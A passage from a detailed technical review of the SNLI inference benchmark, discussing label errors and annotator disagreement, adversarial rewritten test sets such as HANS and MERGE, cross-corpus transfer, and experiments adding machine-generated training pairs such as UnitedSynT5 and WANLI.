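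Recent relabelling projects have focused on other datasets. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the examples checked from two datasets of English sentences translated into logical formulas. Correcting these errors raised the measured accuracy of large language models by 11 to 23 points. Models score too well on SNLI for it to contain nearly as many errors.

A method that needs less human labelling could find at least some of SNLI's remaining flawed labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), several language models relabel a dataset, and experts recheck only the test examples where the models confidently predict a different label from the original. On SNLI, this method would miss errors that the models share with the annotators, and it would need a rule for pairs on which the experts disagree.

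### Why readers disagree

Tying each pair to one photo reduced doubt about whether both sentences refer to the same events, people and places, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that some doubt remained. For example, "a tourist visited New York" entails "a tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York. One of the pairs that divided Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters came from SNLI, and the raters seemed to disagree about whether its two descriptions could fit the same scene.

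Vague words and differing assumptions cause disagreement too. In ChaosNLI, one premise describes a person "gliding with a huge parachute", and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." The 100 voters split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral. Both answers are reasonable, depending on whether the reader counts gliding as falling and assumes the person was in danger.

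In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues tested how far better instructions help. They selected 100 pairs from SNLI and SICK, expecting half to be clear and half controversial. The controversial pairs involved uncertain references, loosely defined words, or inferences valid in only one direction. For example, an artist sculpting with clay may well be making a pot, but someone making a clay pot need not be an artist. Nine graduate students, split into three groups with different instructions, labelled the pairs.

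| Instructions | Agreement on clear pairs | Agreement on controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Based on SNLI's | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| More detailed, with rules for shared references | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| Only brief definitions of the labels | 50.8 | 38.9 |

Having proper instructions helped a great deal, but giving students more detailed instructions than SNLI's made almost no difference to agreement on the controversial pairs. Each group had only three students, so small differences mean little. However, the students with detailed instructions rated fewer pairs as unusually difficult (14, against 20 with SNLI's instructions), so better instructions might have prevented some of SNLI's disputes.

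More context doesn't necessarily make raters agree more either. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski replaced one word in sentences from Wikipedia and asked whether the new sentence followed from the original. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw both sentences, and some saw the whole paragraph around the original. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the increase. But they also contain more details from which readers can draw different conclusions.

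Complicated grammar seems to be only a minor cause of disagreement between labellers. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tagged negation, quantifiers and related features in 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs. These features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement and couldn't identify the most disputed pairs.

This matters for the limited-variation explanation because many of the models' errors fall on disputed pairs, which don't differ noticeably from other pairs in their negation or quantifiers. Training on more examples of these features is therefore unlikely to fix those errors. Other kinds of variety might help more. For instance, a model could learn from more examples how loosely annotators use "falling", though not how to predict an even split.

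### Telling mistakes from real disagreement

A large panel can show that people disagree, but not whether some of them made mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed VariErr NLI to find out. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, with more than one label allowed per pair, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label.

At least a month later, the same annotators saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

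For example, one premise is that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they "can cost as much as $5". The annotators' first answers included all three labels. Only neutral remained after review, because the premise gives a minimum price but no maximum. The annotator who had chosen contradiction rejected their own explanation, although two others found it reasonable.

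| | Distinct labels per pair | Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels whose own author still accepted them | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels that most of the other annotators accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

If each pair has at least one valid label, the first answers contained an average of 0.76 labels per pair beyond that one. Self-review removed about a third of these extra labels, and peer review removed almost two thirds. The share of disagreement that counts as error therefore depends heavily on who reviews the labels. Annotators may reject another person's reading because they didn't think of it, but they may also defend their own mistakes.

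Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%). But by their strict definition only 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, so the higher figure probably counts every pair with at least one rejected explanation. Neither number applies to SNLI's test set, because the pairs came from the part of another corpus with the narrowest majorities.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reuses the VariErr data to estimate separately how difficult each pair is and how consistently the annotators differ from each other. No comparable data exist for SNLI, so the 4.9% of labels that a large panel would probably overturn can't be divided into mistakes and minority views.

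### Whether a single label is the right target

Some researchers reject the idea of a single correct label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that choosing the majority label makes sense only if people generally resolve uncertainty in the same way, which they evidently don't. The two researchers would test models on how well they predict the distribution of human answers. For the parachute pair, the ideal output would be 50% entailment and 50% neutral.

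By this standard, the models of 2020 were far from any ceiling. Nie and colleagues compared each model's predicted probabilities with the human votes, using a distance that runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. Two panels of 100 people were 0.06 apart on the SNLI pairs, while the best model was 0.22 from the human votes. A model that gave every label equal probability was 0.38 away. Higher accuracy didn't reliably bring a model closer to the human distribution. Larger language models have since come closer, but Madaan and colleagues found that they still differed from people more than two groups of people differed from each other.

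Another option is to predict each annotator's answer. In *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020), the model receives an annotator's identity along with the two sentences, so the same pair can have different correct answers for different people. This would help with annotators who consistently interpret "definitely true" more strictly than others.

Some disagreement between annotators is plainly error, so not all of it should be treated as information. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an attempt to collect inferences about sentences such as "She began the book," where the reader must supply the missing activity. Workers often disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario. Typically only one label was correct, so a model trained to match their votes would learn their mistakes. VariErr provides evidence of both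 error and real disagreement, since its annotators withdrew many of their labels but still accepted more than one label for many pairs.

The two views disagree more about what a good test should measure than about the plateau. SNLI's published scores use one label per pair, so the ceiling of about 95% limits them even if a single label is the wrong target. The last few points would then mean less, because a higher score on pairs that divide readers evenly shows only that the model guessed which way five particular people voted.

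Full distributions are also expensive to collect. ChaosNLI needed 464,500 votes and took about a month. Labelling each of SNLI's 9,824 test pairs 100 times would require more than twice as many votes.

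## Tests with rewritten sentences

Researchers can also keep the task and rewrite the sentences instead of rechecking the labels. They change one feature of a pair, such as a single word or the word order, in a way that has a known effect on the correct label, and then check whether a trained model still labels the pair correctly. The model's prediction should change only when the edit changes the correct label.

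| Change | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced in the hypothesis | The man is holding a saxophone | The man is holding an electric guitar | Contradiction |
| Same words, roles reversed | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor | Not entailment |
| Adjective moved to another noun (invented example) | A tall woman pushes a boy | A woman pushes a tall boy | Neutral |
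| Same word replaced in both sentences ("yellow" became "teenage") | A teenage dog runs through a field close to a mountain | A teenage dog runs outdoors | Entailment, as before |

### Swapping one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word in each to make a hypothesis. Every replacement word also occurs in the training set, so none was new to the models. After crowd workers checked the pairs, 8,193 remained. These are easier for people than SNLI's pairs, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% against 87.7%, but most models trained on SNLI scored much lower on them than on SNLI.

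| Model | SNLI test (%) | One-word swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| Residual-Stacked Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 |

Two more SNLI-trained networks, InferSent and HBMP, scored 65.6% and 65.1% in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018).

Because 87% of the new pairs are contradictions, a program that always answered "contradiction" would beat every model in the table. The low scores therefore mainly mean that the networks missed contradictions between nearly identical sentences.

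One cause is that these networks represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which it appears, so words used in similar contexts, such as "Mexico" and "Peru", have similar representations. Decomposable Attention recognised 46% of contradictions when the two words involved had moderately similar representations, but only 20% when the representations were almost the same.

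Training examples can correct this. ESIM's accuracy was 40.2% when no contradiction in the training set contained the same two words, 91.4% when five to nine did, and 98.5% when at least 100 did. It scored 96.1% on colours, which are common in photo captions, and 3.3% on planets.

This is good evidence that SNLI's training data has gaps and that models fail where the gaps are. But the gaps lower the SNLI score only if the SNLI test requires the missing knowledge, and KIM's results suggest that it rarely does. KIM, a version of ESIM that also uses WordNet (a database of relations between words), beat ESIM by 17.9 points on the one-word swaps but by only 0.7 points on SNLI.

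### Keeping the words and changing the grammar

HANS, a test set from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, targets three shortcuts:

- **Word overlap:** the model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, as in the doctor and actor pair above.
- **Subsequence:** the model accepts any unbroken string of words from the premise, and so infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced."
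- **Constituent:** the model accepts any complete clause or phrase from the premise, and so infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS from templates. A model that assumes a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words gets half of them right. They trained their models on MultiNLI, so their results are only indirect evidence about SNLI.

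| Model | MultiNLI test (%) | HANS, shortcut right (%) | Shortcut wrong: overlap (%) | Shortcut wrong: subsequence (%) | Shortcut wrong: constituent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Guessing would score 50% in each HANS column. The models did far worse on the pairs where the shortcut fails because they answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT got every pair wrong when the only change was that the subject and object had swapped places. McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data, since BERT does well on other tests that require it to tell subjects from objects. Retraining on similar examples also largely fixed the problem.

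In *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) swapped the subject and object of SNLI premises to make 971 contradictory pairs, and moved adjectives between nouns to make 1,783 neutral pairs. The seven SNLI-trained networks they tested scored between 85% and 88% on SNLI's development set. None exceeded 5.5% on the swapped pairs, and only DIIN exceeded 10% on the adjective pairs, with 44.6%. ESIM scored 88.2% on SNLI, 2.1% on the swapped pairs and 4.8% on the adjective pairs.

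Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, rewrote the hypothesis "A woman is using a large umbrella" in the passive voice in two ways. "A large umbrella is being used by a woman" keeps the original meaning, while "A woman is being used by a large umbrella" changes it by swapping the roles of the woman and the umbrella.

| Model | SNLI test (%) | Passive, same meaning (%) | Passive, roles reversed (%) |
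|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.6 | 83.0 | 1.1 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 80.8 | 1.4 |
| Pretrained transformer from 2018 | 89.8 | 84.3 | 5.4 |

Decomposable Attention ignores word order by design, so it could never pass this test. It still scored almost 85% on SNLI.

### Replacing words that shouldn't matter

*MERGE* (2025) makes a gentler change, replacing a noun, verb or adjective that appears in both sentences with the same new word in each. This keeps the reasoning, the grammar and the amount of overlap the same. The new words come from language models, and must be more probable in context than the original and belong to the same word class. The dataset uses 2,222 problems from the SNLI test set, with 20 variants of each problem for every word class replaced.

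Plain accuracy barely changed. Across 13 models it fell by an average of 0.9 points.

| Model | Original problems (%) | All variants (%) | Problems with at least 90% of variants right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 89.6 | 88.9 | 84.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 90.5 | 86.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.9 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| ALBERT-XXL | 92.2 | 91.2 | 87.4 |
| OPT-1.3b | 90.5 | 89.1 | 81.9 |

The larger falls of 4 to 9 points that *MERGE* emphasises come from the stricter measure in the last column, which counts a problem as correct only if the model labels at least 90% of its variants correctly. Flawed variants could explain part of these falls. Two of the researchers rated a random sample of 100 variants and judged 91 good. If 9% of all variants are flawed and the flaws are spread at random, about a quarter of the problems have more than two flawed variants out of 20. A model that mislabelled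 every flawed variant would fail those problems.

*MERGE* also provides a rough check on whether rare words keep SNLI scores down. If they did, replacing words with more probable ones should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell slightly. The check is imperfect because the replaced words usually don't decide the label, and a word that is probable in general English may still be rare in SNLI. There is also some evidence that rare words do lower scores. Models missed an average of about 90 original problems but got variants of them right, and for models trained only on SNLI, the new words in those variants were far more common in the training set than the words they replaced.

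For 31 problems, no model labelled any variant correctly. The researchers read these problems and judged only 29% of the gold labels to be correct.

### Training on one corpus and testing on another

Testing on a different corpus changes much more than editing a word does. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK.

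| Model | SNLI test, trained on SNLI (%) | SNLI test, trained on MultiNLI (%) | MultiNLI, trained on MultiNLI (%) | MultiNLI, trained on SNLI (%) | SICK, trained on SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 63.8 | 73.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 65.3 | 73.2 | 56.3 | 53.1 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 66.4 | 76.8 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 68.5 | 77.3 | 61.7 | 55.8 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6 | 69.1 | 80.2 | 64.2 | 56.7 |
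| BERT-base | 90.4 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 75.5 | 56.9 |

They compared each score with the same model's accuracy on the corpus it was trained on. BERT lost 14.9 points when trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, but only 3.6 in the other direction. They concluded that training on several genres helps.

However, SNLI is the easier test, which raises the score of any model transferred to it. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on the target corpus. BERT scored 8.5 points lower on MultiNLI when trained on SNLI instead of MultiNLI, and 10.0 points lower on SNLI when trained on MultiNLI instead of SNLI. The other five models show the same pattern, losing 16 to 18 points on MultiNLI and 19 to 22 on SNLI. Training on the broader corpus therefore didn't transfer any better than training on the narrower one, although SNLI's larger training set may have helped the models trained on it.

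The SICK results also suggest that narrow language isn't the main problem. SICK, like SNLI, consists largely of image descriptions, yet BERT's accuracy fell most on it. One SICK pair describes a child running over fallen leaves and a child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. BERT answered contradiction, which fits SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. The SICK label is neutral, because SICK uses a stricter definition of contradiction. Some of the drop therefore comes from a difference in how the two datasets define the task.

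### Flaws in the rewritten pairs

An edited pair may not have the intended label. Swapping the subject and object of "A man meets a woman" leaves the meaning intact, so Kim and colleagues excluded verbs such as "meet" and "kiss". Nie and colleagues asked people to label 100 pairs of each kind. People labeled 84% of the swapped pairs as contradictions and 88% of the pairs with moved adjectives as neutral. A careful reader would therefore score well below 100% on these tests, but far above ESIM's 2% and 5%. Replacing words can cause the same problem. One *MERGE* variant contained the sentence "The short player is tall," which turned a neutral pair into a contradiction.

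Edited sentences can also be absurd. In *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, a hypothesis-only model retrained on examples with reversed roles recognised 96% of the reversed passives, because they described implausible events, such as a woman being used by an umbrella. A model could therefore pass this test by rejecting nonsense. To avoid this, the researchers also swapped people's names in claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For example, the claim that Lois Lane's name came from Lola Lane's became the claim that Lola Lane's name came from Lois Lane's. The hypothesis-only model scored 16% on these swaps. None of the three full models exceeded 5% before retraining, so they failed even when the edited sentences were plausible.

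Templates can produce sentences that people also struggle with. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they weren't making the models' mistake.

### How much the failures cost on an ordinary test

A model can fail all of these tests and still lose almost no accuracy on test pairs from the corpus it was trained on. McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 of them and the wrong one for 261. The 261 pairs make up 0.07% of the training set, so the shortcut would cause about seven errors in a test set of 10,000 pairs with the same mix. There is no equivalent count for SNLI,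 but its pairs come from a similar writing task.

Word order in general matters little on SNLI. When Nie and colleagues shuffled the words of every training sentence, ESIM's accuracy on the unshuffled development set fell only from 88.2% to 86.8%. It fell more on MultiNLI, from 76.2% to 73.7%.

More varied training data didn't help much either. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis added MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs to SNLI, BERT's accuracy on SNLI rose from 90.4% to 90.6%, which is within sampling error. Three of the other five models did worse than when trained on SNLI alone.

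Some SNLI pairs do expose a weakness that lowers accuracy, though. Nie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on individual words and pairs of words, then selected the 999 development pairs on which it was confidently wrong. In one, the words "not", "standing" and "sitting" suggest a contradiction, although "not standing" and "sitting" describe the same state. ESIM scored 55.3% on these pairs, while individual human annotators scored 80.8%. Matching the annotators would have raised ESIM's overall accuracy by about 2.6 points.

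But these pairs make up a tenth of the development set, so the training set probably contains tens of thousands like them for ESIM to learn from. This points to a limit of the model more than a lack of variety. Disputed labels also contribute, since the annotators' accuracy was 88.3% on the full development set.

The drops in accuracy on rewritten sentences are therefore strong evidence that SNLI accuracy overstated how well the models of 2018 and 2019 could handle other sentences. They are weak evidence that limited linguistic variation lowers scores on SNLI's own test, because most of the inferences the models got wrong are rare in that test.

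### Newer models on the older tests

In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base with ordinary training on MultiNLI scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but still only 52.4% on HANS, barely better than guessing. A method that finds shortcuts and trains the model to rely on them less raised the HANS score to 63.8%.

Larger language models do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI without any training examples. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MultiNLI score to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so GPT-4o rejected entailment more often. Doing so helps on HANS whether or not the model has understood the grammar.

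The newest results come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who tested eight large language models in November 2026. They deleted all the nouns from MultiNLI pairs, which should make many of them impossible to solve. To compare models, they measured the share of above-chance accuracy that survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy after the change − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

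Qwen3.8-27B had an original accuracy of 88.9% and an R of 63, so it still got about 68% of the pairs right without any nouns. Across the eight models, R ranged from 36 to 70 on MultiNLI. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool earlier models, R was only 14 for the smallest model and 19 to 38 for the others.

High accuracy on such damaged sentences could mean that the models had memorised MultiNLI, so the researchers built 316 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. They had other language models write 168 hypotheses in MultiNLI's style and 148 without its best-known clues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the others. This suggests that clues in the remaining words, rather than memorisation, explain most of the effect.

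The models scored between 93% and 98% on the pairs without those clues when the sentences were left intact. These pairs are probably easier than MultiNLI's, because the researchers kept only those for which volunteers chose the intended label. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that language models handle inference mainly by recognising patterns from familiar datasets. The paper bases that view largely on experiments with BERT, and the newest inference study it cites is from 2024.

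## Training experiments that add more varied examples

The failures on rewritten sentences show that SNLI's training data has gaps. If those gaps also lower accuracy on SNLI's own test, as the limited-variation explanation holds, filling them should raise that accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues tried this in 2024 by adding hundreds of thousands of machine-written pairs to the training data, and their model, UnitedSynT5, set the record of 94.7%. Their experiment is the most direct test of the explanation, but Banerjee and colleagues also changed the classifier, its size and the format of the data.

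### How UnitedSynT5 works

Banerjee and colleagues used the premises from 95% (521,898) of SNLI's 549,367 training pairs to generate new hypotheses and kept the other 5% (27,469) as examples for the generator.

FLAN-T5 XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, generated the hypotheses. It was first trained on SNLI, with the crowd workers' hypotheses as the reference. Its prompt then contained a premise, a target label, a short definition of each label and two randomly chosen example pairs. For the premise "A man on patio furniture drinking a beer" and the label contradiction, it wrote "A man is drinking a soda." When the premise described a boy eating a banana, it wrote that the boy was eating a kiwi.

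An existing classifier then labelled every new pair. A filter removed pairs for which the classifier's label differed from the one requested, as well as pairs already in SNLI. It removed 54,216 of the 521,899 new pairs, about 10%. The remaining 467,683 brought the training set to about a million pairs.

In the last step, Banerjee and colleagues wrote a label into each hypothesis and trained two classifiers, one with 335 million parameters and one with 3 billion. Both used GTR-T5, a version of the T5 language model designed for text search.

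### EFL and the 2021 score

Writing the label into the hypothesis turns a three-way choice into a true-or-false question. For example, with the premise "A yellow bulldozer moves dirt in a rocky field," the hypothesis "It is raining" becomes "It is raining. This is neutral." The model has to decide whether the whole statement is true, which it is here because the premise leaves open whether it is raining. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this format to EFL, the method that reached 93.1% accuracy in 2021.

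*Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) introduced EFL as a way to train classifiers from as few as eight examples per class by turning other tasks into inference. To decide whether a film review is positive, the model treats the review as a premise and "This indicates positive user sentiment" as a hypothesis. SNLI's pairs already have this form, so Wang and colleagues point out that the method amounts to ordinary training on them. The only difference is that they trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI before training it on SNLI.

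EFL therefore also tests the effect of more varied data, since MultiNLI covers more genres. RoBERTa-large scored 93.1% with the extra stage and 77.6% without it, but this gap probably overstates the benefit. RoBERTa-large normally scores about 92% on SNLI, and the 77.6% has a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which suggests that some training runs failed. Aluguvelly's RoBERTa-large reached 93.12% on the development set with ordinary training.

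That comparison is reasonably fair, because EFL's 93.1% also seems to be a development score. Wang and colleagues describe it as one and report 9,842 SNLI pairs, which is the size of the development set. But the Stanford NLP Group lists the 93.1% among its test scores. If that listing is a mistake, the best test score before UnitedSynT5 was 92.3%.

### Did variety produce the record?

The new pairs may have added little variety. They reuse SNLI's premises, so they contain no new scenes or genres, and the generator that wrote their hypotheses was trained on SNLI. Banerjee and colleagues don't measure whether the added pairs have a wider vocabulary, more kinds of grammar or more types of inference than the originals.

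In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) trained a similar generator, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, to write hypotheses for MultiNLI and found that it showed "poor creativity". Many of its entailed hypotheses repeated part of the premise, and many of its contradictions only added a negation or another simple change. The soda and kiwi examples from UnitedSynT5 are much like these.

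The filter makes the problem worse. The existing classifier will tend to mislabel new pairs that require an inference it can't handle, and the filter will then remove them, so most of the remaining pairs are ones the classifier could already solve.

The added pairs could still help because their labels might be cleaner than those in the original data. Most of SNLI's training pairs have only their writer's label, while every new pair has a label on which two models agree. A gain from cleaner labels would support the label explanation.

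Banerjee and colleagues do not report a control run that trains the same classifier on SNLI alone. For filtering, they used a GTR-T5-XL classifier, the same design as their final model, but they do not give its accuracy. If they had trained that classifier only on SNLI's original pairs, its accuracy would provide the missing comparison.

Without a control, the best evidence is a comparison with models of similar size. The 335-million-parameter version scored 93.5%, 0.4 points above EFL's RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters. That gap is about one standard error of the difference if EFL's score comes from the development set. The small version beat the 2020 record of 92.3%, also set with RoBERTa-large, by a more convincing 1.2 points. But RoBERTa and GTR-T5 were pretrained differently, which may explain some or all of that lead.

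Model size clearly mattered, since both versions of UnitedSynT5 used the added data and the larger one scored 1.2 points higher. That difference is half of the record's lead over 92.3%, or three quarters of its lead over 93.1%.

Banerjee and colleagues also report results on MultiNLI and on e-SNLI, which adds written explanations to SNLI's pairs.

| Test | RoBERTa-large, 355 million (%) | UnitedSynT5, 335 million (%) | UnitedSynT5, 3 billion (%) |
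|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.7 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7 | 89.8 | 94.0 |
| MultiNLI | 90.2 | 89.8 | 92.6 |

The small version beats RoBERTa-large only on SNLI. Its accuracy is 3.7 points lower on e-SNLI than on SNLI, a difference of about 360 pairs on a test of SNLI's size, which is odd because the two datasets use the same sentence pairs. The small version scores 89.8% on both e-SNLI and MultiNLI, so one figure may be a copying error. If both are correct, its advantage on SNLI is hard to trust.

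It is also unclear how Banerjee and colleagues calculated the test scores. With labels written into the hypotheses, the natural method is to make three versions of each test pair, one per label, and choose the version the model rates most likely to be true. But their classifier has three outputs, one per label, which doesn't fit a true-or-false question, and they don't explain how it chose its answers. They describe making three versions of each training pair, but their algorithm makes only one, with the correct label. A model trained only on that version would never see a false statement. The 94.7% score probably doesn't come from including the correct labels in the test hypotheses, because the model could then have read off the answers and scored almost 100%.

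### Experiments with a control

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, generated millions of SNLI-style pairs and trained a model with and without them, a comparison that is missing for UnitedSynT5. They also tested the model on Gururangan and colleagues' hard pairs, whose labels a simple classifier can't predict from the hypothesis alone.

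| Training data | Training pairs | SNLI (%) | Hard pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI alone | 549,000 | 90.45 | 80.34 |
| SNLI and generated pairs | 1,142,000 | 90.72 | 81.45 |
| SNLI and generated pairs | 2,577,000 | 90.85 | 81.99 |
| Generated pairs alone | 549,000 | 88.59 | 80.41 |
| SNLI and generated pairs, filtered to weaken label clues | 928,000 | 88.08 | 82.82 |

Adding about 590,000 pairs, somewhat more than UnitedSynT5 used, raised accuracy by 0.27 points. Adding two million raised it by 0.40 points, or about 39 test pairs, which is below the half point needed for significance. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose by 1.65 points. Since these pairs make up about a third of the test set, they account for the entire gain, and accuracy on the easier pairs must have fallen slightly.

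These results make it unlikely that the added pairs alone account for UnitedSynT5's record. They don't rule out a larger effect in a bigger, stronger classifier, which might make better use of the extra data.

Generated pairs help much more when a model has few training examples. In *Leveraging Moment Injection for Enhanced Semi-supervised Natural Language Inference*, Park (2025) trained BERT on small samples of SNLI. Park adapted three copies of the language model Llama 3, each to write hypotheses for one label, and used them to write 45,000 new pairs for SNLI captions outside the sample.

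| Human-labelled pairs per label | BERT without generated pairs (%) | BERT with generated pairs (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 63.4 | 78.9 | 15.6 |
| 1,000 | 71.9 | 79.0 | 7.1 |
| 2,500 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 3.7 |

The gain roughly halves at each step. If it kept shrinking at the rate of the last step, it would be only about 0.2 points with the full corpus, which has about 183,000 training pairs per label. That is a long extrapolation, but it agrees well with what Wu and colleagues measured.

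Park's experiments also raise doubts about filters like UnitedSynT5's. To reduce the effect of wrong labels, Park adjusted BERT's internal representation of each generated pair so that its mean and spread matched those of a human-labelled pair. With this adjustment, keeping every generated pair gave 82.7% accuracy. Discarding pairs on which BERT was less than 90% confident lowered accuracy to 81.9%, and replacing the requested labels with BERT's own lowered it to 80.9%. Park attributes the second drop to confirmation bias, in which a model trained on its own predictions learns to repeat its mistakes.

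### Adding new domains

A better test of variety would use sentences that differ from the original corpus. Hosseini and colleagues created such a dataset, GNLI, with 684,929 pairs in 38 domains, including recipes, legal documents, song lyrics and phone conversations. One large language model wrote the premises, and a second, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on MultiNLI, wrote a hypothesis and label for each premise.

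They trained T5 models of three sizes on MultiNLI, GNLI or both. They then tested the models on MultiNLI and on a collection of 11 tests that ask whether a text is factually consistent with its source. Scores on that collection are averages, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | MultiNLI, trained on MultiNLI (%) | MultiNLI, trained on GNLI (%) | MultiNLI, trained on both (%) | 11 other tests, trained on MultiNLI | 11 other tests, trained on GNLI |
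|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small (60 million parameters) | 83.4 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 63.5 | 72.1 |
| T5-large (770 million) | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 77.8 | 84.7 |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | 92.1 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 82.8 | 85.8 |

Training on GNLI instead of MultiNLI improved results on the other tests by 3 to 9 points. But adding GNLI to MultiNLI barely changed accuracy on MultiNLI itself. T5-XXL gained 0.02 points, and T5-small did slightly worse. These results are consistent with the idea that limited variety in a training corpus lowers accuracy on other language but not on the corpus's own test.

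GNLI is an imperfect test of the idea. When three of the researchers labelled 500 of its pairs, the generated labels matched their majority label only 80% of the time, so labelling errors may have cancelled some of the benefit. MultiNLI was also more varied than SNLI to begin with, so extra variety could help it less. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that adding MultiNLI's training data, which includes genres missing from SNLI, raised BERT's accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points.

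For *WANLI*, an earlier dataset, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) targeted difficult patterns instead of new domains. They started with the quarter of MultiNLI's training pairs on which RoBERTa-large's confidence in the right answer had varied most during training. They showed GPT-3 small groups of similar pairs and asked for more. In one original pair, a part with a 5% chance of being free of defects has a 95% chance of having a defect. GPT-3 produced a pair in which 1% of the seats are vacant and 99% are occupied.

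Their filter did nearly the opposite of UnitedSynT5's. For each new pair x and each label y, they looked at the probability p that RoBERTa-large gave the label at the end of each pass e through the training data. They then calculated

σ(x) = the largest value, over the three labels y, of the standard deviation of p(y | x) across the passes e

A high σ means that the model's predictions for the pair kept changing. Crowd workers labeled only the half of the pairs with the highest σ and corrected the wording where necessary, which produced 107,885 pairs.

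RoBERTa-large did better on all eight tests from other sources when trained on WANLI than when trained on MultiNLI, which has almost four times as many pairs. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS and from 32.4% to 41.1% on ANLI. Adding MultiNLI's pairs to WANLI's lowered most of these scores.

Although WANLI was the most helpful dataset on other tests, it is a poor substitute for MultiNLI's training data on MultiNLI's own test. Hosseini and colleagues found that T5-XXL scored 84.6% there when trained on WANLI and 92.1% when trained on MultiNLI. WANLI's smaller size and shortage of contradictions (only 15% of its pairs) probably explain some of the gap.

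Generated text can also be less varied than human writing. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, trained Llama 2 on MultiNLI and had it write 1.8 million pairs. In 3.9% of the generated entailment pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, compared with 1.6% in MultiNLI. They expected training on this data to make a classifier rely more on word overlap and so do worse on HANS. This happened in some settings, but not consistently. Extra human-written pairs usually gave better HANS scores than generated ones.

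On MultiNLI, generated pairs helped the less trained classifiers almost as much as human-written pairs did, but neither kind made a significant difference for the well-trained classifiers.

### Editing existing pairs to change the label

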